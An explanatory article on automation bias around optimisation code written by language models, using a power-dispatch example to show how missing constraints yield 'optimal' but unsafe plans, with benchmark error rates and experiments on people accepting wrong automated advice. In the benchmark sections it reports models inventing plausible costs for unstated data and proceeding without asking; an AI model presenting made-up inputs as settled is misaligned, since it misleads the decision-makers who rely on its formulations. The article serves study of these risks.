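# Automation bias and optimisation code written by language models: trusting and checking solver answers in critical infrastructure

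## What a solver's "optimal" does and does not promise

Mathematical optimisation is a way of choosing the best plan from all those a situation allows, such as the cheapest way to run a group of power plants or the smallest stock that keeps every shop supplied. It is a core part of operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions. Finding such a plan requires a formulation, which is a mathematical statement of the decision, and a solver, which is a program that finds the best plan for whatever formulation it receives.

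Writing formulations used to require a specialist. Large language models can now turn a plain-language request into a formulation and the code that runs the solver, so a grid planner or stock manager with no training in optimisation can have a schedule within minutes. The formulation may describe a slightly different problem from the one they have, and the solver will return "optimal" either way.

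### The parts of a formulation

*Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models* (Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on making optimisation accessible to managers, gives the general form of an optimisation problem as minimising f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0. Here x stands for the decision variables, the quantities the solver may choose. The objective, f, is the quantity to minimise or, in other problems, maximise. The functions g and h express the constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet.

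A small example from electricity supply has all of these parts. A city needs 100 megawatts (MW) for the next hour. Plant A can produce up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), but it stands outside the city, and the line that connects it carries at most 70 MW. Plant B is inside the city and can produce up to 60 MW at $50 per MWh. With a and b for the two outputs in MW, the formulation is:

```
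minimise    20a + 50b         cost in dollars per hour
subject to  a + b = 100       the city's demand
            a ≤ 70            the line from plant A
            0 ≤ a ≤ 100       what plant A can produce
            0 ≤ b ≤ 60        what plant B can produce
```

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. Since b must equal 100 − a, the cost is 5,000 − 30a, so every megawatt moved from plant B to plant A saves $30 an hour. Plant A must supply at least 40 MW because B can supply only 60, and the line limits A to 70 MW. The best plan is therefore 70 MW from A and 30 MW from B, which costs $2,900 an hour, compared with $3,800 when A supplies 40 MW.

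The line limit is binding, which means it restricts the best plan. The city would pay less if the line could carry more power. Plant A's 100 MW capacity is not binding, and the plan would stay the same without it.

Grid operators call this kind of problem economic dispatch. The US Department of Energy's *The Value of Economic Dispatch* (2005), a report to Congress, quotes the legal definition, under which the operator seeks the lowest cost while "recognizing any operational limits of generation and transmission facilities". Under this definition, a plan that ignores the line limit in the example is not economic dispatch. The example leaves out much that the Department lists, such as reserves for emergencies, the time generators take to change their output, and limits from fuel supply and environmental law. Udell (2026), in *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, a lecture at Stanford,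 cites one power-systems problem whose description runs to 64 pages.

The example is a linear program because its objective and constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. Solvers handle such problems efficiently. Many real decisions also involve whole numbers, especially the choice to switch something on or off. These require an integer program, or a mixed-integer program if some variables can still take fractional values. Suppose plant B cannot run below 40 MW once it is switched on. The formulation then needs a variable u that can only be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and the constraint 40u ≤ b ≤ 60u. Plant A cannot serve the city alone because of the line, so B has to run at 40 MW or more. The best plan becomes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, at a cost of $3,200.

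Integer programs are much harder to solve. Wasserkrug and colleagues note that most of those that arise in practice are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A solver can take much longer on one correct formulation of a decision than on another, and choosing between formulations is part of the specialist's skill.

### What the solver reports

In the programming language Python, for the commercial solver Gurobi, the example takes a few lines:

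```python
import gurobipy as gp
from gurobipy import GRB

m = gp.Model()
a = m.addVar(ub=100)          # MW from plant A, at least 0
b = m.addVar(ub=60)           # MW from plant B, at least 0
m.setObjective(20*a + 50*b, GRB.MINIMIZE)
m.addConstr(a + b == 100)     # demand
m.addConstr(a <= 70)          # line from plant A
m.optimize()
print(m.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL, a.X, b.X, m.ObjVal)
```

The last line prints "True" for the optimal status, followed by 70, 30 and 2,900. PuLP, a free library for the same kind of work, prints the word "Optimal".

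Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* lists seventeen possible statuses, and three matter most here. It defines optimal as "Model was solved to optimality (subject to tolerances)", where tolerances are the small numerical margins the solver allows. Infeasible means the solver has proved that no plan meets all the constraints. In the example, this would happen if the city needed 140 MW, because the line and plant B together can deliver only 130. Unbounded means the objective can improve without limit, which usually points to a missing constraint. If a programmer left out the line, plant A's capacity and the rule that b cannot be negative, the solver could keep raising A's output, offset it with negative output from B, and cut the cost by $30 at each step. Most of the remaining codes cover runs that stopped early, for instance because time or memory ran out, and a plan from such a run may not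 be the best one.

In these definitions, "model" means the formulation as written in the code. The optimal status is a strong guarantee about that formulation, since it rules out every better plan, including those nobody thought of. Udell calls solvers "extremely reliable", and the papers on generated formulations generally agree. But the guarantee does not cover the actual city, plants or line that the formulation is meant to describe.

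If we delete the line of code above that sets the limit of 70, the program still runs and the solver still reports the status as optimal. Its plan now takes 100 MW from plant A and nothing from plant B, at $2,000 an hour. Carrying out this plan would mean trying to send 30 MW more through the power line than it can carry. This is a silent failure, in which generated code runs and returns a plan but encodes the wrong problem.

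The faulty plan is also $900 an hour cheaper than the correct one because its formulation lacks a constraint. Removing a constraint leaves every previously acceptable plan available and may add new ones, so the minimum cost can only fall or stay the same. A missing constraint therefore tends to produce plans that look attractive to the person who has to approve them.

Sometimes a fault leaves the cost unchanged and can't be seen in the answer, so a correct plan on one day is weak evidence that the formulation is correct. Suppose the code omits plant B's limit of 60 MW instead. At a demand of 100 MW, the plan is still correct, with 70 MW from plant A and 30 MW from plant B. At 140 MW, the correct formulation is infeasible, but the faulty one gives an optimal plan with 70 MW from plant B, 10 MW more than it can produce.

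### From request to plan

Several people or programs handle a written request before it becomes a plan. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three linked objects: the description in ordinary language, the mathematical model, and the solver code that implements the model. The solver then runs the code and returns the plan. *NED-Tree* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole chain as a single function from the text of a problem to a numerical answer, and assumes that the solver is reliable. If it is, a wrong plan must come from the request, the data, the formulation or the code.

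Before language models, an optimisation specialist worked through this chain with the decision-maker. Wasserkrug and colleagues break the work into five steps: understand the problem, build a mental model of it, translate that into a formulation, tune the formulation for speed, and validate it against the real decision. When the pair found discrepancies at the last step, they returned to an earlier one, often several times. In a large organisation, the roles might divide roughly as follows.

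| Step | In the example | Before | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Supply the city at least cost | Stakeholder, who owns the decision | Stakeholder or domain specialist |
| Facts and limits | Capacities, prices, rating of the line | Domain specialist, such as a grid engineer | Whoever types the request |
| Formulation | Objective and constraints | Operations researcher | Language model |
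| Code | The Python lines above | Programmer, or the operations researcher | Language model |
| Solution | 70 MW and 30 MW | Solver | Solver |
| Validation | Can the line carry this? | Operations researcher with the stakeholder | Nobody, unless someone arranges it |

The operations researcher and the programmer, who were highly trained, are no longer involved. Udell cites figures from 2023 showing that 81% of Gurobi's commercial users had advanced degrees, 49% in operations research. The domain specialist may also be left out if a manager types the request without asking the engineers.

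Without operations researchers, a project loses their questions and explanations as well as their labour. A request such as "supply the city at least cost" may leave out the power line because everyone in the control room knows about it. An operations researcher from outside would have to ask how the power reaches the city, and would be there later to explain what the formulation assumes. A language model can ask questions too. When Wasserkrug and colleagues played managers in conversations with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, now an old system, it asked sensible questions about the business problem. It then asked the user to confirm the mathematical formulation, although the researchers had told it that the user was a business decision-maker. They call this "an unrealistic request from a business user". Newer systems may manage the conversation better, but somebody still has to confirm that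 the formulation is right, and that person is often a non-expert who may know the grid or the business very well but cannot read or judge a formulation.

Wasserkrug and colleagues also see an advantage in having a language model write a formulation instead of proposing a plan directly, because an optimisation specialist can inspect the formulation. This seems right to the extent that a specialist does inspect it, which the paper recommends for high-stakes decisions.

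### Automation bias and the warnings about generated code

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and neglect to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users who "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". Researchers have observed this pattern in aviation, medical diagnosis and other settings.

The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied the bias for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In the version of the example without the line limit, a dispatcher who orders 100 MW from plant A, with the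 line's rating on display in the same room, makes a commission error. A dispatcher who relies on the software to flag an overloaded line, and misses the overload because no warning appears, makes an omission error. A silent failure is likely to lead to both errors together, because the wrong plan and the missing warning have the same cause.

Over-reliance is the outcome in which a person accepts an automated output that is wrong, and under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting one that is right. Over-reliance does not always come from automation bias. A stock manager might check everything in a plan that they are able to check, find nothing wrong, and still approve a plan that came from a faulty formulation. The distinction matters in practice because urging people to be more careful may reduce neglect but will not teach them to read a formulation.

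Hu and colleagues applied the idea of automation bias to generated optimisation code in April 2026. Their system, NED-Tree, breaks complicated mathematical terms into pieces that a solver accepts, so that the generated code runs more often. In an appendix on potential risks, they warn that language models may introduce subtle errors into otherwise well-formed code, and that these errors could lead to costly or unsafe decisions in critical infrastructure such as energy grids and supply chains. They also warn that the fact that the code executes "might induce automation bias", with non-experts trusting the solver's output without verifying the underlying formulation. They call for human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must examine and approve an output before it takes effect.

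The second warning is a conjecture about users, but the study involved no users. The team only compared computed answers with reference answers on ten collections of test problems. The conjecture is still plausible, because even a non-expert understands that a crash means something went wrong, and NED-Tree is good at preventing crashes. On the linear problems in the team's own collection, all of NED-Tree's code ran but about 61% of the answers were correct, so the remaining errors occurred without a crash to alert anyone. If users do trust code more because it runs, making code run more reliably could increase misplaced trust even as it reduces the total number of errors.

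Zhou and colleagues (September 2026) name over-reliance on generated solver code in high-stakes settings as the main societal risk of their own system, which searches for and repairs silent failures. They write that executable models still sometimes contain wrong objectives or lack important constraints, and they recommend that domain experts audit generated models before deployment. This too is a statement of risk, as the project collected no data on human subjects. The auditor should be chosen with some care, because an operations researcher who can read the algebra may not know that a particular power line exists, and a grid engineer who would recognise a missing line limit at once in a diagram may not notice its absence from a page of algebra.

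Also in September 2026, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026) raised the concern in *SOVER* about the tool of the same name, which checks whether two formulations are equivalent. A language model matches up the variables of the two formulations, and a logic program then tests for equivalence. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal worry that practitioners in fields such as healthcare logistics "might over-rely on automated approvals" from such a tool, and let a flawed model through because the language model matched the variables wrongly. They did not test this on practitioners either. But the warning applies to any automated check added to the chain, since a non-expert who cannot judge the formulation usually cannot judge the program that approved it either.

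## How generated models go wrong without an error message

Without the line limit, the dispatch code overloads the line when demand is 100 MW but gives a correct plan when demand is 60 MW. At the lower demand, Plant A supplies the whole city without using the line's full capacity, so the cost is $1,200 an hour with or without the limit. The table compares the two formulations at five levels of demand, with outputs in MW and costs per hour.

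| Demand | Correct formulation | Without the line limit | Overload on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A 60, B 0, $1,200 | A 60, B 0, $1,200 | none |
| 80 | A 70, B 10, $1,900 | A 80, B 0, $1,600 | 10 |
| 100 | A 70, B 30, $2,900 | A 100, B 0, $2,000 | 30 |
| 120 | A 70, B 50, $3,900 | A 100, B 20, $3,000 | 30 |
| 140 | infeasible | A 100, B 40, $4,000 | 30 |

The solver reports an optimal solution to the faulty formulation in every row. A planner who tried the code on a few mild nights, with demand below 70 MW, would find nothing wrong.

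### Why a matching value is weak evidence

Researchers usually test a generated formulation by solving it and comparing the best value with a reference value for the same problem. The code without the line limit would pass this test at a demand of 60 MW.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generalise the objection in *ORGEval*, noting that two formulations can agree on one set of data by coincidence and disagree on another. They argue that a correct formulation has to work for all the data it might receive. In the example, that means every combination of demand, prices and capacities. They add that the test is uninformative when the correct formulation is infeasible, as it is in the example at 140 MW, because there is no value to compare.

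Matching plans and costs do not prove that two models are equivalent either. Talebi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models*, notes that non-equivalent linear programs can have the same optimal solution, as the two dispatch formulations do at 60 MW.

Wang and colleagues propose instead to compare the formulations without solving them. Their method turns each one into a graph, with a node for every variable and every constraint, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. This would expose the missing line limit at any demand, since one graph would lack a node. But the method requires a correct formulation for comparison, which someone who asks a language model for a formulation does not have. The test is also deliberately strict, and treats some valid rewritings of a formulation as different.

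### Why omissions do more harm in an optimiser

In most software, a missing check does harm only when the bad case comes up. Suppose a dispatch program omits the line limit. At a demand of 100 MW, it accepts any output from plant A between 40 and 100 MW, and half of that range would overload the line. A program that chose at random might avoid an overload, but a solver returns the cheapest plan, which here also causes the largest overload.

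This applies beyond the example. Suppose a formulation omits one constraint and therefore reports a lower cost than the correct formulation would. If its plan satisfied the missing constraint, that plan would also be allowed in the correct formulation, which would then report a cost at least as low. The plan must therefore break the constraint. Any saving from the omission comes from doing what the constraint forbids, and the saving is largest when the omitted constraint is expensive to satisfy.

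Errors in estimates have a related effect, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Someone who picks the option with the best estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate was too favourable. In their simplest case, quoted on the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated, even though none of the estimates was biased. Similarly, if three power plants all really cost $30 per MWh and the cost forecasts have a standard deviation of $5, the cheapest forecast will average about $25.75, but the buyer will still pay $30.

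*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results for options with different true values. The corrected results still show that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

The two effects need different remedies. The optimizer's curse can occur even when the formulation is correct. The plan then works as intended but costs more than forecast, and Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates statistically before choosing a plan. In the dispatch example, every price and capacity is exact, but nobody can carry out the plan because the model omits the line limit. Adjusting the numbers will not restore the missing limit. A real plan may suffer from both effects.

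### Four families of error

A missing constraint is only one possible error. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had operations researchers sort the possible errors into 83 types across four families. Under the paper's standard, a model is correct if the mathematical formulation matches the written description and the code matches the formulation. Objective, variable and constraint errors break the first match, and implementation errors break the second.

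Objective errors (18 types) make the solver optimise the wrong quantity. A company that delivers chilled food may want its longest route to be as short as possible, so that no load warms up. If the formulation minimises total distance instead, a solver planning for two vans would choose routes of 80 km and 10 km over two routes of 50 km, because the total is lower. Omitted costs are also objective errors, and they behave much like omitted constraints. If a staffing formulation counts wages and hiring costs but leaves out the cost of dismissals, dismissals are free in the model, and the solver's plan may involve firing and rehiring people as demand changes.

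Variable errors (18 types) concern what the solver may choose. The most common textbook case is a quantity that should be a whole number but is allowed to take fractions. In the version of the dispatch example where plant B cannot run below 40 MW, the on/off variable u must be 0 or 1, and the best plan costs $3,200 an hour. If the code lets u take any value between 0 and 1, the solver can set it to 0.5, which means plant B is half switched on. The constraint 40u ≤ b ≤ 60u then allows plant B to produce 30 MW, an output it cannot sustain, and the cost falls to $2,900 an hour.

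Constraint errors (31 types) include rules that are missing and rules that are present but don't mean what was intended. Suppose a machine needs five consecutive days of repair. If the formulation only requires five repair days in total, the solver can scatter them across the month. Someone reading the formulation quickly would find nothing missing, because it contains a repair constraint.

Implementation errors (16 types) occur when the formulation is right but the code departs from it. In a stock-planning formulation, each month's closing stock normally equals the previous month's closing stock plus deliveries minus sales. If the code creates the stock variables but never adds this equation, the solution can include stock that was neither delivered nor carried over. A reviewer who reads only the algebra will see the equation and miss the fault.

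Some errors can raise the cost of a plan rather than make it look cheap. Li, Guo and colleagues also describe a supply problem in which several warehouses may share one customer's order, but the formulation allows only one warehouse per customer. The resulting plan obeys every real rule but may cost more than necessary, or the solver may find no plan at all. Such an error doesn't endanger anything, but the user may never learn that a better plan existed.

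### How often these errors occur

Li, Guo and colleagues gave 484 problems to 13 language models, and operations researchers examined all 6,292 outputs by hand. About a third of the outputs contained an error. The reviewers found variable errors in 1,126 outputs, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and objective errors in 92. Some outputs contained more than one of these types.

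One very small model, Qwen3-4b, skews these totals because it produced 397 of the 675 outputs with implementation errors. Among the other twelve models, constraint errors were about twice as common as implementation errors. Variable errors include redundant or interchangeable variables, which mainly slow the solver down, so they do not always mean a wrong plan. Objective errors were few. The models usually understood what the user wanted to minimise or maximise, and went wrong on the variables and constraints.

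In the same data, 4,788 outputs from the 13 models reproduced the reference value, but 580 of those, about 12%, still contained an error that value matching missed. The share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model specially trained in optimisation. Such errors would typically involve a constraint that does not bind on the test data, like the line limit at 60 MW, or a fractional variable that happens to come out whole.

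Ranking models by value matching can also put the wrong model first. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, another specialised model, matched the reference value on 90.3% of problems, the highest rate in the study. But only 71.9% of its outputs were fully correct, which put it seventh. Kimi-K2.5 ranked first for full correctness, at 85.1%.

Li, Guo and colleagues left out stronger commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the 484 problems were too easy for them to produce many errors. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how the best systems available in 2026 perform.

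*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a second study also led by Zhong Li, tests some of those systems on harder problems. Its 561 tasks, called EfficientOpt, were built mainly to measure how fast generated formulations solve, which first required checking which answers were right. Each language model received a written problem and a description of the data, and wrote code for Gurobi. An answer counted as correct if the solver reported an optimal status and the value matched a verified reference. The last column below gives the share of "optimal" results that were wrong, calculated from the study's counts.

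| Language model | Correct | "Optimal" but wrong value | No "optimal" result | Wrong share of "optimal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 | 10 | 39 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 447 | 23 | 91 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 442 | 36 | 83 | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 441 | 25 | 95 | 5.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 433 | 23 | 105 | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 394 | 27 | 140 | 6.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 390 | 40 | 131 | 9.3% |
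| Qwen 3.5 122B | 369 | 28 | 164 | 7.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 315 | 33 | 213 | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 313 | 56 | 192 | 15.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 208 | 37 | 316 | 15.1% |
| All | 4,264 | 338 | 1,569 | 7.3% |

The last column matters most to a user, who sees the word "optimal" and has no reference value to check the answer against. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one in fifty answers reported as optimal was wrong. Of the 1,907 unsuccessful attempts, 82% ended without an optimal status, usually in a way that would alert the user. The other 338 returned a wrong answer with an optimal status.

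These figures could be too low for today's use because Li, Huang and colleagues checked values, so their correct counts may include formulations that were right only on the test data. The figures could also be too high, because the tasks were built to call for particular expert techniques, which makes them harder than many everyday requests, and because language models have improved since. A rate near 2% for the strongest system is probably a fair starting point for a clearly stated problem of moderate difficulty, but we would not rely on it for any particular kind of problem.

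This caution is needed because the errors cluster. Two groups of tasks, one about rewriting products of variables in linear form and one about adding variables step by step during the solution, contain 9% of the tasks but produced 32% of the silent failures. On the five step-by-step tasks, the solver reported the optimal status for 41 of 55 programs, and 26 of those 41 gave the wrong value. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, solved none of the five, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved three. Five tasks are too few to rank models, but they show that a language model with a good average can still fail nearly every time on one kind of problem, and a non-expert has no easy way to tell whether their problem is of that kind.

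The specialised models did much worse. Li, Huang and colleagues tested five models that other teams had fine-tuned (trained further) on optimisation problems. Only 458 of the models' 2,805 programs reached the optimal status, and 166 of those 458, or 36%, had the wrong value. The 7-billion-parameter version of SIRL, whose family had matched many reference values on the easier problems, solved none of the 561 tasks. In 504 of them, its program would not compile or lacked the function that the test required, so most of its failures were easy to notice. An organisation that prefers a small specialised model, perhaps because it can run the model on its own computers, should not assume that special training makes up for size.

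### Small changes that make problems harder

Hu and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when a familiar problem changes slightly. They took 100 linear problems from existing benchmarks and produced 200 nonlinear ones by editing problems of this kind by hand. Some edits raised the variable in a cost to a power, for instance changing 3x to 3x³. Others introduced a ratio (for example, by limiting average cost) or a charge that applies only above a threshold. Accuracy fell by 20% to 50% across the three methods tested: GPT-5 on its own, a multi-step system built on GPT-5, and a specialised model.

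Most of these failures would have been visible, because the language model often wrote correct mathematics but passed it to the solver in a form the solver does not accept, and the program stopped with an error. But the ratios and thresholds also caused silent faults. Some formulations omitted the rule that a denominator cannot be zero, and others contained invented figures for stepped costs. Ratios and thresholds are common in business, where volume discounts and start-up charges are routine.

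Nonlinearity does not explain all the errors. GPT-5 solved 61% of the nonlinear problems but only 45% of the linear ones in the separate collection that Hu and colleagues wrote themselves. About 89% of its programs for the linear problems ran, but about half of those gave a wrong answer. Many problem descriptions in this collection are long and include irrelevant background, as real requests often do, and this may have caused more errors than the mathematics did.

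### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these tests start from a problem that someone has already made complete and clear. The reviewers of EfficientOpt, for example, revised or rejected any task with a serious ambiguity. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) finds that most benchmarks assume complete specifications. Few test whether a language model can tell that a request is not ready to be modelled, work out which facts are missing, and judge when it has asked enough questions. The assumption is understandable because a benchmark needs a single right answer, but a grid planner's first message is rarely complete.

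Some published problems were incomplete by accident. *OptiMind* (2025) describes an assignment problem that gives the cost of sending an aircraft on two routes, followed by "and so on". OpenAI's o-series models, an earlier generation of reasoning models, made up plausible costs for the missing routes and carried on. Another problem required the lowest cost and the largest coverage area at once, with no rule for trading one against the other. The researchers repaired such problems by hand before using them, which is sensible for a benchmark but removes a source of error that users will meet.

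An invented number can do as much damage as a missing constraint. Suppose the request to supply the city leaves out plant B's price, and the language model fills in $15 per MWh instead of the true $50. The best plan then runs plant B at its full 60 MW and plant A at 40 MW, with a reported cost of $1,700 an hour. This plan is within the limits of the line and both plants, but it actually costs $3,800 an hour, $900 more than the correct plan. Every constraint is right, so a check of the formulation's structure would miss the error.

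A language model could avoid this by asking for the price. However, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could recognise ambiguous general questions when asked to judge them, but rarely sought clarification when asked to answer them. Supplying background documents made the models less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The study did not cover optimisation, so the findings may not apply here. If they do, a planner who attaches a long file of operating procedures may get fewer questions back, even if the file does not include the price.

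Talebi notes that researchers have paid very little attention to whether language models can formulate problems with random quantities, such as future demand. His own tests used only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are now old. In the example, if tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120 MW, a formulation that uses the average of 100 MW will give an optimal plan that leaves the city short half the time, unless the operator can change the plan later. Somebody also has to decide what probability of a shortage is acceptable before any formulation can be correct, because a request to "keep the lights on" does not specify one.

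The size of the problem also matters. Wang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks put the description and all the data into one prompt, which keeps the problems small. In practice, the data are usually in separate files, and the code may read the wrong column or skip part of a table.

The hardest case is a rule that nobody writes down. Li, Guo and colleagues include such rules in their taxonomy. For example, an airline crew's working days normally have to start and end at its home base, even if the request does not mention it. Training may supply a language model with conventions like this, but it cannot supply the fact that a particular line outside a particular city carries at most 70 MW. If the planner leaves that limit out of the request, a formulation without it matches the description perfectly, and the code matches the formulation. The code would count as correct by the standard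 that the reviewers applied to those 6,292 outputs.

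## What experiments show about accepting automated advice

If a formulation leaves out the line limit because nobody mentioned it, the person who approves the plan is the last one who can stop it, and may well have the line's rating on a nearby display. Psychologists have studied this kind of situation since the 1990s, mostly in cockpits and hospitals. They give people an automated aid that is usually right, make it wrong a few times, and count how often people follow the wrong advice even though better information is available.

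### Simulated cockpits

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task, half with an automated aid and half without. According to Skitka's report to NASA, each student flew eight short flights, using a joystick to keep the aircraft on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button.

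The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of them, no prompt for six, and a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told the students in advance that the gauges and the map were always accurate and that the aid was not. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure of 6.0 was calculated by subtraction from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
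|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt from the aid | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid made omission errors, missing 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following 65% of its wrong instructions even though the gauges and map on the same screen showed the correct information.

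Over all 100 events, the students with the aid made five more correct responses than those without it. Skitka and colleagues stress in their abstract that the students without the aid did better, which is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. An organisation that measured only average performance would rightly conclude that the aid helped, and might never notice the new errors that came with it.

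The students estimated that the aid gave correct alerts about 81% of the time, when the true figure was about 94%. They followed its wrong instructions anyway, so a user who says "I know it makes mistakes" may still not be checking its answers.

Professional pilots have made errors similar to those of students who played a simulator for course credit and had little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, and afterwards they wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Ignoring a real fire is worse than shutting down a healthy engine, which partly excuses the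 pilots, but they knew the correct procedure and did not follow it.

Adding a second person did not obviously help either. In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Some were trained that they must verify the aid's instructions, some also learned about automation bias, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither the second person, the training nor the prompt made a significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Commission errors averaged 3.25 out of six.

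### Attention, expertise and the difficulty of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and attributed most of the errors to attention. People doing several tasks at once shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. They call this poor monitoring complacency, and treat it and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

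A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, focused on software that advises clinicians, also found that over-reliance can lead people to adopt wrong decisions. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, cites the review among the evidence that users who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias.

Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested people prescribing medicines with software that was sometimes wrong. Participants made omission and commission errors, but neither harder prescribing tasks nor interruptions measurably affected the bias. In a review the same year, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera proposed that the difficulty of checking the advice matters more than how busy the person is. *Cognitive reshaping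 and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that users are more likely to defer to an output as it becomes harder to confirm.

This finding is the most directly relevant to optimisation. Checking an output took very little effort or knowledge in the cockpit experiment, because people only had to look at another part of the screen. In the dispatch example, comparing plant A's 100 MW with the line's 70 MW is nearly as easy for someone who thinks of doing it. But a person has to read the formulation to discover that the code lets a power plant be half switched on.

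An experiment with radiologists provides good evidence on how far expertise protects people from wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

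| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced group but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The columns compare right advice with wrong advice, so the drop reflects both the loss of helpful suggestions and the harm from misleading ones. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than a hospital would tolerate in a real product.

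Results from medical practice look less dramatic. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases. Accepting wrong advice about a power line at the same rate would still be a serious problem.

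Expertise can also fade with disuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% less able to detect tumours without AI after several months of using it. If grid planners stop making schedules themselves, they may lose some of the intuition that lets them notice a bad one.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

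The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group given flawed recommendations and 90.5% in the other group.

These averages cover all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, they differed by about 28 points on the faulty cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

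The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. Other experiments have compared advised and unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

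Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found the same with the general public. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

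Participants solving puzzles could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Across the experiments, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7%, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

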